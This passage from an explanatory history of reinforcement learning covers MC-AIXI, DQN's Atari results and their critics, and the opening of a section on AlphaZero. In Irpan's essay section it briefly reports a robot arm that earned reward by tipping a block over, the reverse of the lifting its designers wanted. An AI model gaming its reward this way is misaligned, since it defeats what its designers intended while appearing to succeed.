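The Tiger problem shows why even a small task can need planning. The agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door to the tiger loses 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and identifies the correct door 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the safer-looking door loses 6.5 points on average. After two matching results, that door is safe about 97% of the time, and opening it gains about 6.7 points on average. MC-AIXI had to learn all of this from experience, and then needed more than ten seconds to choose each move.

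MC-AIXI needed little search for poker but a lot of practice. Even perfect play in its seat wins only 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, so luck makes good decisions hard to tell from bad ones. A person playing one hand every ten seconds without a break would need about 19 months to play five million hands.

MC-AIXI matched or beat two earlier general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task those programs could run. U-Tree had no public reference version, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own. They also replaced MC-AIXI's tree search with a much simpler planner that compares only the first action of each simulation. Scores hardly changed on most tasks, which they attributed to their "modest set of test domains", where learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. On Extended Tiger, however, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

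### Pac-Man through 16 bits

The ninth task, Pac-Man, was much larger, with a 17 × 17 maze, four ghosts and about 10⁶⁰ possible states. At each step the agent received a 16-bit observation instead of the screen. Four bits showed the adjacent walls, four showed whether a ghost was in view in each direction, four did the same for food, three gave the smell of nearby food, and one showed whether a power pill was active.

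MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its score rose as experience increased from 2,500 to 250,000 cycles and as search increased from 500 to 5,000 simulations per move. On the eight smaller tasks, about 1,000 simulations were usually enough for good play, so Pac-Man was the main evidence that the method could improve with more resources.

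Veness and colleagues wrote that these "consistent improvements" made them optimistic that the agent would scale with more computing power. They had early results from running the search on four to eight processor cores and from replacing the random actions in its simulations with learned ones. They also proposed richer kinds of prediction tree. But they wrote that it would be "unrealistic" to expect the current version to handle real-world images or audio.

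Each cycle of Pac-Man took 26 bits (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward), so a 96-bit context covered fewer than four moves. The same context would cover less than one row of a 100 × 100 black-and-white image. A deeper tree would cover more, but the program keeps separate counts for each distinct context, so it would need an enormous amount of experience to fill the tree.

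### "Chess will be the next step"

News of MC-AIXI spread before the paper appeared. On 31 October 2009 Shane Legg, Hutter's former doctoral student and soon to be a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke to about 50 people at a London meeting of the transhumanist group UKH+. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reported that MC-AIXI could already learn tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors, mazes, Tiger problems and simple computer games such as Pac-Man. It added that the developers were now teaching MC-AIXI checkers and that "Chess will be the next step."

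The 2011 paper has results for neither game. Its only board game is tic-tac-toe, played against an opponent that moved at random. Chess would have been much harder, because no short stretch of recent bits reliably describes a chess position and its threats.

MC-AIXI took up about two of Legg's 43 slides. Legg ended the talk with a scenario for the early 2020s in which researchers ran almost human-level programs on the largest supercomputers before anyone had a practical theory of how to make them safe. He based it on cheaper computing, progress in deep belief networks (an early form of deep neural network) and a better understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Wood nevertheless counted MC-AIXI among the "forms of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that safety research had to outpace. He thought it "reckless" to rely on general AI arriving after the 2020s.

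In 2012 Hutter called MC-AIXI a "practical breakthrough" that had finally muted the criticism that his work was only a theory. He wrote that AIXI could learn to play Pac-Man and other games by trial and error "without any domain knowledge". But the program that played these games was MC-AIXI, and the proofs of AIXI's optimality do not fully apply to it. Although the agent was not given the rules of Pac-Man, its designers had chosen 16-bit observations that contained almost exactly the information a player needs.

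He also named a specific goal, a single algorithm that could learn all of the hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s by trial and error. He said this would be "sensational" and thought it seemed feasible for a variant of MC-AIXI. He was right to expect rapid progress on arcade games but wrong about the method. Between 2013 and 2015, DQN, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, learned dozens of Atari games from the screen. Silver, Veness and Legg were among its authors.

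### The 2014 argument on LessWrong

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI, argued in 2014 about whether MC-AIXI was a reason to worry. One side held that anyone could now download a working general AI that was merely inefficient, and that a planet's worth of computing power would make it superhuman. A member who had written a version of the program thought even that much computing power would not be enough. They argued that context trees put too much weight on the latest bits and are bad at connecting events separated by noise, and that the search has to try every action at least once, which is hopeless when there are many actions. But they saw these as technical problems that a better predictor might solve.

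The sceptics replied that, since the field began, people had been presenting poor programs as general AI that only needed scaling up, and that the scaling up had never happened. One said that TD-Gammon was a better cause for alarm, but that it was already 22 years old and did not fit a story about imminent danger.

That remark looks perceptive now, since methods descended from TD-Gammon's went much further than those descended from context trees. But its author was mocking the alarm rather than making a forecast, and the first DQN results had come out the year before. The other side also made a good argument, that reducing general intelligence largely to predicting sequences was valuable because researchers can measure progress on prediction. GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text, later gave that argument much more support than MC-AIXI had.

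### Little follow-up from other researchers

Respected venues accepted the work. The AAAI conference, one of the main meetings in AI, published a shorter version, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the full paper. Scopus lists 119 citations of the full paper by Veness and colleagues, a respectable number for specialist work but small for a breakthrough in general AI. Hutter complained in 2012 that most machine-learning researchers were not interested in general AI.

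Few mainstream researchers seem to have written down what they expected of MC-AIXI, and citation counts are a better measure of attention than of belief, so the researchers' later work is better evidence of what they thought. The field, including some of MC-AIXI's authors, turned to neural networks. Silver later led the work on AlphaZero, which kept a learned evaluation and sampled tree search but had no context trees.

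### Legg's dates

Five weeks after his Halloween talk, Legg (2009) published a forecast in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his probability distribution, and he was 90% sure that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg does not mention MC-AIXI in the post. He argued that supercomputers would reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020, so finding the right algorithms would matter more than computing power. (No machine in the standard ranking passed that mark until 2022.) Neuroscientists had told him that within ten years they would understand the brain's reward learning, which seemed to be a kind of temporal-difference learning. He thought the cortex would be much harder to understand, but guessed that deep belief networks or similar methods would be able to do its job within a decade.

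Legg had already been predicting 2025 for ten years, so the demonstration he had just shown to an audience does not seem to have changed his date, although he knew the work well and was unusually optimistic about general AI.

His later forecasts vary more than the repeated "2028" suggests. In a 2011 interview, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, which leaves far more room for a late arrival than his 2009 range. At the end of that year, he kept his main forecast and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. The closest match may be DeepMind's Gato, a single network that played games, captioned images, chatted and controlled a robot arm, but it came in 2022 and did not process sound.

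IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years* reports that in 2023 Legg still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he has since repeated the figure for "minimal AGI", his term for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI" three to six years after that, and says it would cover the whole range of human thought, including the work of great scientists and composers. Because he has made the target more precise without changing the date, it is hard to judge how accurate the original forecast is.

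### AIXI approximation in 2025 and 2026

Theorists still use AIXI as a reference point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "theoretical gold standard" for a single learning agent, but also describes a serious flaw that Jan Leike and Hutter published in 2015. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and an unlucky choice of language can give AIXI a strong initial belief that it will never receive reward again if it departs from some arbitrary routine. AIXI then never departs from the routine, so it never discovers its mistake. Hutter's guarantee of accurate prediction does not help, because it covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes. Making the agent explore more can fix the problem.

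Researchers are still looking for more practical versions of AIXI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) builds on Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible sequence of them. In theory, Self-AIXI can match AIXI's performance if it explores enough. But *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) cites the MC-AIXI paper, by then 14 years old, as its example of a practical approximation.

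Hutter and Legg both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. *From AGI to ASI* treats universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence and considers four ways of getting closer to it: scaling up existing systems, finding new paradigms, combining many agents, and using AI to improve AI. Directly approximating AIXI is not listed as one of the four, though it could count as a new paradigm.

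### Judging the reactions

MC-AIXI did what its makers reported. They published the code, compared the agent with other programs and listed the resources it needed. But they gave it compact, well-chosen observations and tuned its settings for each task, so the claim that it used no domain knowledge was too strong.

The paper correctly reported that MC-AIXI played better with more experience and search. Its authors were slightly too optimistic about further scaling, because the largest test used only 16 bits per observation and the curves showed improvement only on inputs that context trees could handle. The paper itself explained why the current model could not handle images. Hutter's suggestion in 2012 that a variant might learn hundreds of arcade games was harder to justify, and he did not say how much would have to change.

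The method worked on a wider variety of tasks than TD-Gammon's had, from mazes to poker, but the agent learned each task from scratch, without using what it had learned in the others. Playing checkers and chess would have required much better predictions as well as more practice, and the talk of chess as the next step went well beyond the evidence.

People who ignored MC-AIXI as a route to general AI lost little. But anyone who also dismissed Hutter's arcade-game goal as remote misjudged the timing by more than he did, since DeepMind had a program learning Atari games from raw pixels less than two years after he wrote.

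## DQN, 2013 to 2015: one network learns dozens of Atari games

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a program from the London company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. "One network" here means one design, which DeepMind trained from scratch for each game, so a copy trained on Breakout had learned nothing about Pong. The learning rule and settings were also the same for every game, and the program scored close to or above a professional games tester on 29 of 49. Its input was 28,224 pixel values at a time, whereas MC-AIXI had played its small version of Pac-Man using 16 well-chosen bits.

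The games ran in the Arcade Learning Environment, a test platform that other researchers had built around an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. It suits reinforcement learning because the games vary widely, a computer can play them without limit, and the score provides a reward that researchers don't have to design.

### Rating actions instead of positions

TD-Gammon could rate the position after each legal move because it had the rules. An Atari agent does not know what pushing the joystick left will do, so DQN rates the actions themselves. Q(s, a) stands for the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. Q-learning, an algorithm that was already more than 20 years old, improves these ratings from experience:

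Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it has reached, and "max" is the highest rating among the actions a′ available there. As before, α is the step size. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the agent rates an action at 2, takes it, earns 1 point, and reaches a situation where the highest-rated action has a rating of 3. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. With α at 0.1, the rating rises from 2 to about 2.2.

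DeepMind set the discount factor γ to 0.99, and DQN made about 15 decisions per second. A reward 100 decisions away, or about seven seconds, so counted for 37% of its value. A reward 30 seconds away counted for 1%, and one a minute away for about 0.01%. This discounting suits a game where the player shoots something every few seconds, but works very badly in a game with long stretches between rewards.

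A table with a rating for every possible screen would be too large, so DQN used a convolutional network, a type of neural network that slides small pattern detectors across an image and so can recognise a ball wherever it appears. The program shrank each frame to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four so that the network could detect movement. The network output one rating for each joystick action. The agent usually took the highest-rated action, but sometimes acted at random to explore.

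### Keeping the network stable

Researchers had known since the 1990s that this combination could fail. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the network trains on only a small part of the game at a time. If the agent starts moving mostly left, most of its new experience comes from the left side of the screen. Each update also changes the targets, because they depend on the weights being updated.

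DeepMind's first remedy was experience replay. The program stores up to a million of its most recent experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. It then trains on random batches of 32, so each batch mixes old and new experiences, and each experience is used several times.

The second remedy was a target network, a copy of the network that the program holds fixed and refreshes only at intervals. The copy supplies the "max" term:

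target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

where θ⁻ stands for the copy's older weights. The runaway example from the discussion of TD-Gammon, in which position A (rated w) leads to position B (rated 2w) and then to a certain loss, shows what each device contributes. If w starts at 1 and the learner trains only on A, a frozen copy holds the target at 2, so w climbs to 2 and stops. But at the next refresh the target becomes 4, so the copy slows the runaway without preventing it. Replay brings in experiences from B, whose target is 0. With equal numbers of both, w settles at 0.4 before the first refresh and keeps shrinking towards the correct value afterwards.

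There was no proof that either device would work for a large network. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on Google's research blog, that switching off replay severely reduced performance.

### Seven games, then 49

DeepMind's first paper appeared in December 2013. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took TD-Gammon as their starting point. They noted a "widespread belief" that its approach worked only in backgammon, and wondered what 20 years of faster hardware and better networks would do for it. This first version of DQN used replay but no target network. Its average scores on seven games were:

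| Game | Random play | Best earlier linear learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human on three games and was far behind on three others. Mnih and colleagues attributed the poor results to the need for longer-term strategy in those games. They changed only one setting between games. DQN normally processed every fourth frame, but it processed every third in Space Invaders because the blinking lasers were invisible at the usual interval.

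The second paper came out in *Nature* in February 2015, with a larger network, the target network and five times as much training. In it, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, scored DQN on 49 games relative to random play and to a professional games tester, who had about two hours of practice on each game:

100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

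This formula gives 560% for Breakout and 6% for Seaquest when applied to the 2013 scores. Of the 49 games, DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 and passed 75%, the paper's threshold for "human-level", on 29.

DQN's best results relative to the tester were in Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall, where it bounces around and clears bricks without further help. Its worst results were in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Gravitar and Frostbite. In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to climb ladders, swing from a rope and jump over a skull before earning any points. An agent that starts by acting at random almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from.

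DQN still had some human help, though much less than MC-AIXI. The researchers picked the settings by trial and error on five of the games, told the program which joystick actions had an effect in each game, and ended a training episode whenever the player lost a life. During training, they also counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 so that one step size would suit all the games, but this meant the agent couldn't tell large rewards from small ones.

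### Google buys DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, about a month after the first DQN paper. Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, put the reported price at £400 million, or $617 million. Walsh (2015), in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, put it at $400 million and thought that results like DQN's had inspired the purchase. Google was also acquiring sought-after researchers while Facebook, Baidu and Twitter were hiring in the same field, so the price is poor evidence of what anyone at Google expected from DQN.

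DeepMind's statements mixed modesty with ambition. Nature World News quoted Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, calling DQN the "first significant rung on the ladder" to showing that general learning systems can work, and also a "baby step". Hassabis said that general-purpose intelligent machines were still decades away. But he told reporters that a program able to drive in a racing game should, "with a few real tweaks", be able to drive a real car. Kumaran and Hassabis suggested that "this kind of technology" could help build products such as a Google app that plans a backpacking trip through Europe on request. They also hoped it would lead to discoveries in climate science and medicine, but they gave no dates for any of this.

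DQN impressed outside researchers. Nathan Sprague of James Madison University, who had written his own version of it, told Gibney it was "surprising and pretty impressive" that one system could learn several games without adjustment. He thought the technique might help robots solve problems by interacting with their surroundings. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, called its combination with deep networks "a big deal". Gibney also wrote that mastering one game did not make the program better at the next. Nature World News wrongly reported that DQN did not have to "re-learn" to adapt to an entirely new game.

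Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, praised the result but pointed out that TD-Gammon had never done as well at chess, Go or checkers as it had at backgammon. He thought deep learning suited things people do without much thought, such as recognising a cat or playing an arcade game, and that it was "much less clear" whether it would be good at high-level reasoning such as proving difficult theorems. He suspected a backlash would come within a few years, once the technology fell short of the expectations that came with so much money.

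### 924 hours of Frostbite

In the best-known criticism, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues called DQN a significant advance but argued that it learned very differently from a person. Their example was Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before the temperature falls to zero.

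DQN trained on 200 million frames of Frostbite, or about 924 hours of play, and replayed each frame about eight times on average. The human tester practiced for two hours, yet DQN scored less than 10% of what the tester did. Improved versions of DQN soon reached 83% and 96%, but they still needed far more practice than the tester. After two hours of play, the 83% version was barely better than random play. It reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours.

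Two of the paper's authors tried the game after each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes of practice, their best single games reached 7,810 and 6,710 points, while the professional tester had averaged 4,335. This was an informal test, and both players knew what they hoped to show. But it suggests that the tester's scores were not a very high bar, which weakens the phrase "human-level" and makes DQN's slowness look worse.

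The comparison can seem unfair, because a person who sits down to play Frostbite already knows about ice, falling, birds and video games, whereas DQN starts with random weights and has to learn to see. Lake and colleagues accepted this and considered it the central point. They argued that a machine that learns like a person needs some equivalent of that knowledge, including a basic grasp of objects and other agents, and a model of what causes what. They listed other goals that a person could switch to immediately but DQN could not pursue without retraining, such as getting the lowest possible score, catching as many fish as possible, or beating a friend by only a little. They also predicted that changing the colours of objects would ruin DQN's performance, but did not test this.

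How much the criticism matters depends on the use. Slow learning is a minor problem where simulation takes little compute, as it does for Atari, but a severe one for a robot that would wear out long before it had practised for 924 hours. Inflexibility matters wherever the task keeps changing.

### Did it need a deep network?

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), at Franklin & Marshall College and the University of Alberta, asked whether DQN's success came from deep learning or from simpler ideas that its network happened to contain. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, they built a program with no deep network. It finds blobs of a single colour on the screen and records facts such as "there is a yellow blob just below a red one", both within the current screen and between it and the screen five frames earlier. It rates each action by a weighted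 sum of these facts. About 115 million such facts are possible, but most never occur in a given game.

The team ran this program 24 times on each of the 49 games. Its best run passed the 75% mark on 34 games, compared with 29 for DQN, but its median run passed it on only 20. A single run on a randomly chosen game had an estimated 41% chance of beating DQN's published score. On an ordinary processor, the program made between 56 and 300 decisions a second, while DQN made about five.

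Liang and colleagues also found problems with DeepMind's evaluation. DeepMind had trained DQN only once on each game, although training involves a lot of luck. It had also reported scores from the best set of weights found during training instead of the final set, which can hide a later collapse in performance. These choices prevented a proper statistical comparison and may have made DQN's scores somewhat too high.

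The shallow program shows that Atari was easier than it looked, and that playing it well is weak evidence that a network has discovered anything profound about a game. But it does not show that deep learning was unnecessary. Liang and colleagues chose which facts their program would record by studying DQN's network, and earlier linear programs that lacked this guidance had scored far lower. They judged their program "likely slightly worse overall" and did not want to diminish DQN's importance. A list of coloured blobs would also be of little use with photographs, where convolutional networks were already succeeding.

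### Moving the paddle

If DQN had learned how a bouncing ball behaves, it should have been able to handle small changes to Breakout. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues tested this with A3C, DeepMind's faster successor to DQN. They trained A3C on ordinary Breakout and then raised the paddle by a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points, while their own program, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, averaged 41.4.

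This test was not entirely fair to A3C. A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had, while the rival program received a ready-made list of the objects on the screen. When A3C also received information about the objects, its average rose to 11.1. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation (2018)* ruled out too little training as the explanation. In that study, A3C trained until it scored more than 400 points on the normal game, but it then scored at most 3 on altered versions. Further training from the old weights did not help, and in some cases it made the results worse.

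Later agents have the same problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested DQN and several later agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games. They chose changes that should make a game easier or leave it about as hard, such as making the cars stand still in a road-crossing game. Every type of agent did significantly worse overall. One reason is that agents learn shortcuts. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle, but it then fails when the opponent stops moving. In an online study, 128 people adapted far better than the agents did. However, IMPALA, a DeepMind agent from 2018 with a more elaborate network, still beat the human experts on average after the changes.

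### "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet"

By 2018 many researchers had tried the method on problems of their own. Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, described the results in a widely read essay, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He wrote that whenever someone asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it could not, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

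Some of Irpan's complaints concerned how much play these programs needed to learn. Rainbow, a 2017 program that combined several improvements to DQN, needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match the human score on the median Atari game. The original DQN did not reach that level even after 200 million frames. Ordinary planning methods could also beat DQN at Atari by searching ahead in the emulator, though Irpan admitted that the comparison was unfair because they had a perfect model of the game and DQN had none.

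Training was also unreliable. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, one of the simplest standard tasks, changing only the random starting point. Three of the ten runs failed, and by the field's standards this counted as working. Agents also found ways to earn reward without doing what their designers wanted. One group wanted a robot arm to pick up a block and rewarded it for raising the block's bottom face, but the arm learned to tip the block over instead.

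Irpan then looked for practical uses and could confirm only two, both at Google. One reduced data centres' power consumption and the other helped design neural networks. He found that the successes tended to have unlimited experience that was easy to generate, a simplified version of the problem, self-play, and a clear reward that was hard to cheat. Atari games offer that kind of experience and reward, but most problems outside games offer neither.

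As the "yet" in his title implied, he thought deep reinforcement learning could be made to work. He suggested several ways to do it, including learning models of the environment, learning rewards from human ratings, and using reinforcement learning only to fine-tune a system already trained by other means. He told readers to ask him again in a few years.

About two years later, Chen Tessler of the Technion in Israel replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised, with methods that needed less experience, learned from human preferences and coped with unfamiliar conditions. Much of the disagreement is over what "works" means. Tessler meant that an algorithm consistently finds good solutions to complex tasks, most of them in simulation. Irpan wanted something closer to image recognition, where a newcomer could download a trained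 network and expect it to do well. By that standard, Tessler's examples were progress but did not establish that deep reinforcement learning worked.

### When the gaps closed

Methods that dealt with exploration directly were the first to make progress on the games that DQN could not play. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, improved results on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye by starting the agent from points that human players had reached. This helped the agent find rewards, but it depended on human play. Go-Explore, which Uber's AI laboratory introduced in 2018, did not. It recorded the places it had reached, returned to promising ones and explored from there, and it scored far above the average person on Montezuma's Revenge. Its main version returned to a place by reloading a saved state of the game, which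 a robot in the real world cannot do.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in what had become the usual Atari test set. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, attributes this to a meta-controller, a part of the program that chose how much to explore and how heavily to discount distant rewards in each game, so the agent no longer had to use a single value of γ everywhere. Agent57 showed that these methods could reach human scores on every game in the set, but it strengthened the Frostbite complaint about how much experience they needed. It trained on tens of billions of frames for the hardest games, compared with DQN's 200 million.

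Researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley addressed that complaint in 2021 with EfficientZero. It built on MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game and plans with it. After about two hours of play on each game, roughly the practice time of DeepMind's tester, its median result across 26 games was better than the human score. Lake and colleagues had asked for faster learning five years earlier, and had recommended learned models as one way to get it. But EfficientZero's model started from nothing in every game and had no built-in notion of objects, and the program still scored far below the human on some games, including Frostbite.

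Blüml and colleagues showed that the third gap remained in 2025. Agents that learned one game from scratch still struggled when that game changed slightly.

None of these programs became a useful product by itself, but their techniques spread. In 2020 Google researchers reported steering high-altitude balloons with a descendant of DQN that had trained in a simulator. The most important use of reinforcement learning came in chatbots and followed two of Irpan's suggestions. Developers first train a language model on text and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, often with a reward learned from human ratings. These systems usually don't use Q-learning, and most of their knowledge comes from the text.

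### How the reactions hold up

The main finding was real. DeepMind released its code, Sprague and others wrote their own versions, and a long series of programs improved on DQN. The exact numbers are less trustworthy, because using a single training run per game and choosing the best weights probably raised DQN's scores a little, and "human-level" meant 75% of the score of one tester with two hours of practice.

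The original DQN algorithm levelled off, and more play alone did not bring it up to human scores on the median game. Rainbow reached those scores with better algorithms and less than a tenth of the experience. The general approach kept improving for years, so anyone who took DQN's failure on Montezuma's Revenge as a permanent limit was underreacting.

Enthusiasts were most wrong about transfer. The method carried over to dozens of games and later to some engineering problems with good simulators, which is more than TD-Gammon's or MC-AIXI's did in their first years. But the trained networks hardly transferred, even to Breakout with a higher paddle. Gibney had reported in the first week that DQN's learning did not carry over from one game to the next, so Hassabis's idea that a few tweaks could let a program that plays racing games drive a real car went beyond the evidence available then. Computers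 can now plan the backpacking trip on request, but that ability came from language models, and the Atari results gave no reason to expect it.

The Atari gaps closed within about six years of the *Nature* paper, except that agents still struggled with altered games. Useful applications took longer and remained few. The backlash Walsh predicted came roughly when he expected, in Irpan's essay, but it did not slow investment in deep learning. Walsh was too pessimistic about theorem proving, because deep learning systems have since proved difficult theorems. Irpan's judgement holds up best, because he separated what the method could do in 2018 from what it might do later, and because two of the routes he listed turned out to matter a great deal. Hassabis's "decades" now looks too cautious if today's language-model agents count as general-purpose machines, but he did not define that term precisely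 enough to be sure.

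## AlphaZero, 2017: chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play with only the rules. It followed two Go programs, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned without human games, and two months later AlphaZero extended its method to chess and shogi. As with DQN, DeepMind used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each.

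### Forecasts before AlphaGo

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued about the risks of AI with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky granted that a program could in theory learn superhuman chess by trial and error, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. But he pointed out that people had instead worked out the right algorithm themselves and run it on hardware that could do things they couldn't. He thought the same was true of most useful superhuman programs, and that learning general intelligence by trial and error would take a perfect simulation of the entire real world.

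His history was right. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the programs that followed it combined deep search with evaluation rules that people had written and tuned. The nearest exception was Meep, a 2009 program by three of the MC-AIXI researchers and Alan Blair, who co-wrote the critique of TD-Gammon. Meep started with random weights, learned by self-play and won 13 of 15 games against international masters, but it relied on hand-made inputs and a conventional chess search.

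Go was harder than chess because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, rather than 35, and nobody could write a good value function for it. In July 2014, the computer Go researchers Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto reported in *Go-bot, go* that the best programs played like very strong amateurs and that progress had slowed. They expected programs to match the best humans "eventually". They also wrote that nobody had found a truly successful way for a program to learn any given game from its rules alone. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* the same year that beating a top player might take ten years, though he did not like making predictions.

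Fan Hui lost 15 months after the article by Schaeffer and colleagues appeared. Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) that people had thought such a win was "at least a decade away", and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016) repeated the figure. Both were written after the win, so Coulom's hedged guess is a better guide to what specialists had believed. His guess was a fair reading of the trend in 2014, but by the following year a convolutional network that did no search could win 11% of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program.

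AlphaGo was mostly consistent with Karnofsky's view, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were not. AlphaGo's first network learned from 30 million positions in games between people and predicted the players' next move with 57% accuracy.

### How search trains the network

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a probability p for each legal move, and the other is v, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The weights start at random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats four steps:

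1. From the current position, run 800 simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not seen, gets the network's rating of that position, and adds the rating to the average for every move along the way.
2. Choose a move at random, in proportion to how many simulations tried it. Continue in this way until the game ends with result z.
3. Adjust the weights so that v moves closer to z, and p moves closer to π, the share of simulations that each move received.
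4. Play more games with the improved network.

In the first step, each simulation picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average rating so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the simulations have tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. MC-AIXI's search used a similar rule but had no P to tell it which moves were worth trying. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. A move with an average of 0.1, a probability of 0.6 and 60 tries scores 0.20. One with an average of 0, a probability of 0.3 and only 9 tries scores 0.30, so the next simulation tries that one.

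The third step reduces this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the 800 simulations split 200, 560 and 40 because the second move turned out better than it looked. The middle term is then 1.09. It would be 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search. If the network predicted a result of 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Training raises the network's probability for the second move and lowers its predicted result for the position.

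The search usually finds better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. Imitating the search therefore improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much the search added in the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The finished program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. They also trained an identical network on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

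### Doing without dice

Tesauro had credited the dice with much of TD-Gammon's success, because they kept self-play varied. Go has no dice, and self-taught Go programs before AlphaGo, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, had never got beyond a weak amateur level. AlphaZero varied its games in two other ways. It chose moves at random in proportion to the number of simulations each had received, and it started each search by mixing the network's move probabilities with random noise, weighted at 25%. A move that the network gives a probability of zero may get a noise value of 0.2, which raises its probability to 0.05, enough for the search to try it. The search soon drops the move if it is bad, and the network learns to play it if it is good.

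Search also helped with the sharp tactics of chess. A network that evaluates a position without looking ahead will often miss them, but a search that plays out the next few moves may catch them. AlphaZero's search averages the ratings of many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel, whereas conventional chess search assumes best play by both sides and can pass a single large error up to its rating of a move.

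Two smaller choices dealt with other problems from the 1990s. The program counted very long chess and shogi games as draws, so even random games had a result. It also trained its rating of every position directly on the final result, which avoided the gradual loss of information that Thrun had worried about.

### Nine hours on 5,000 chips

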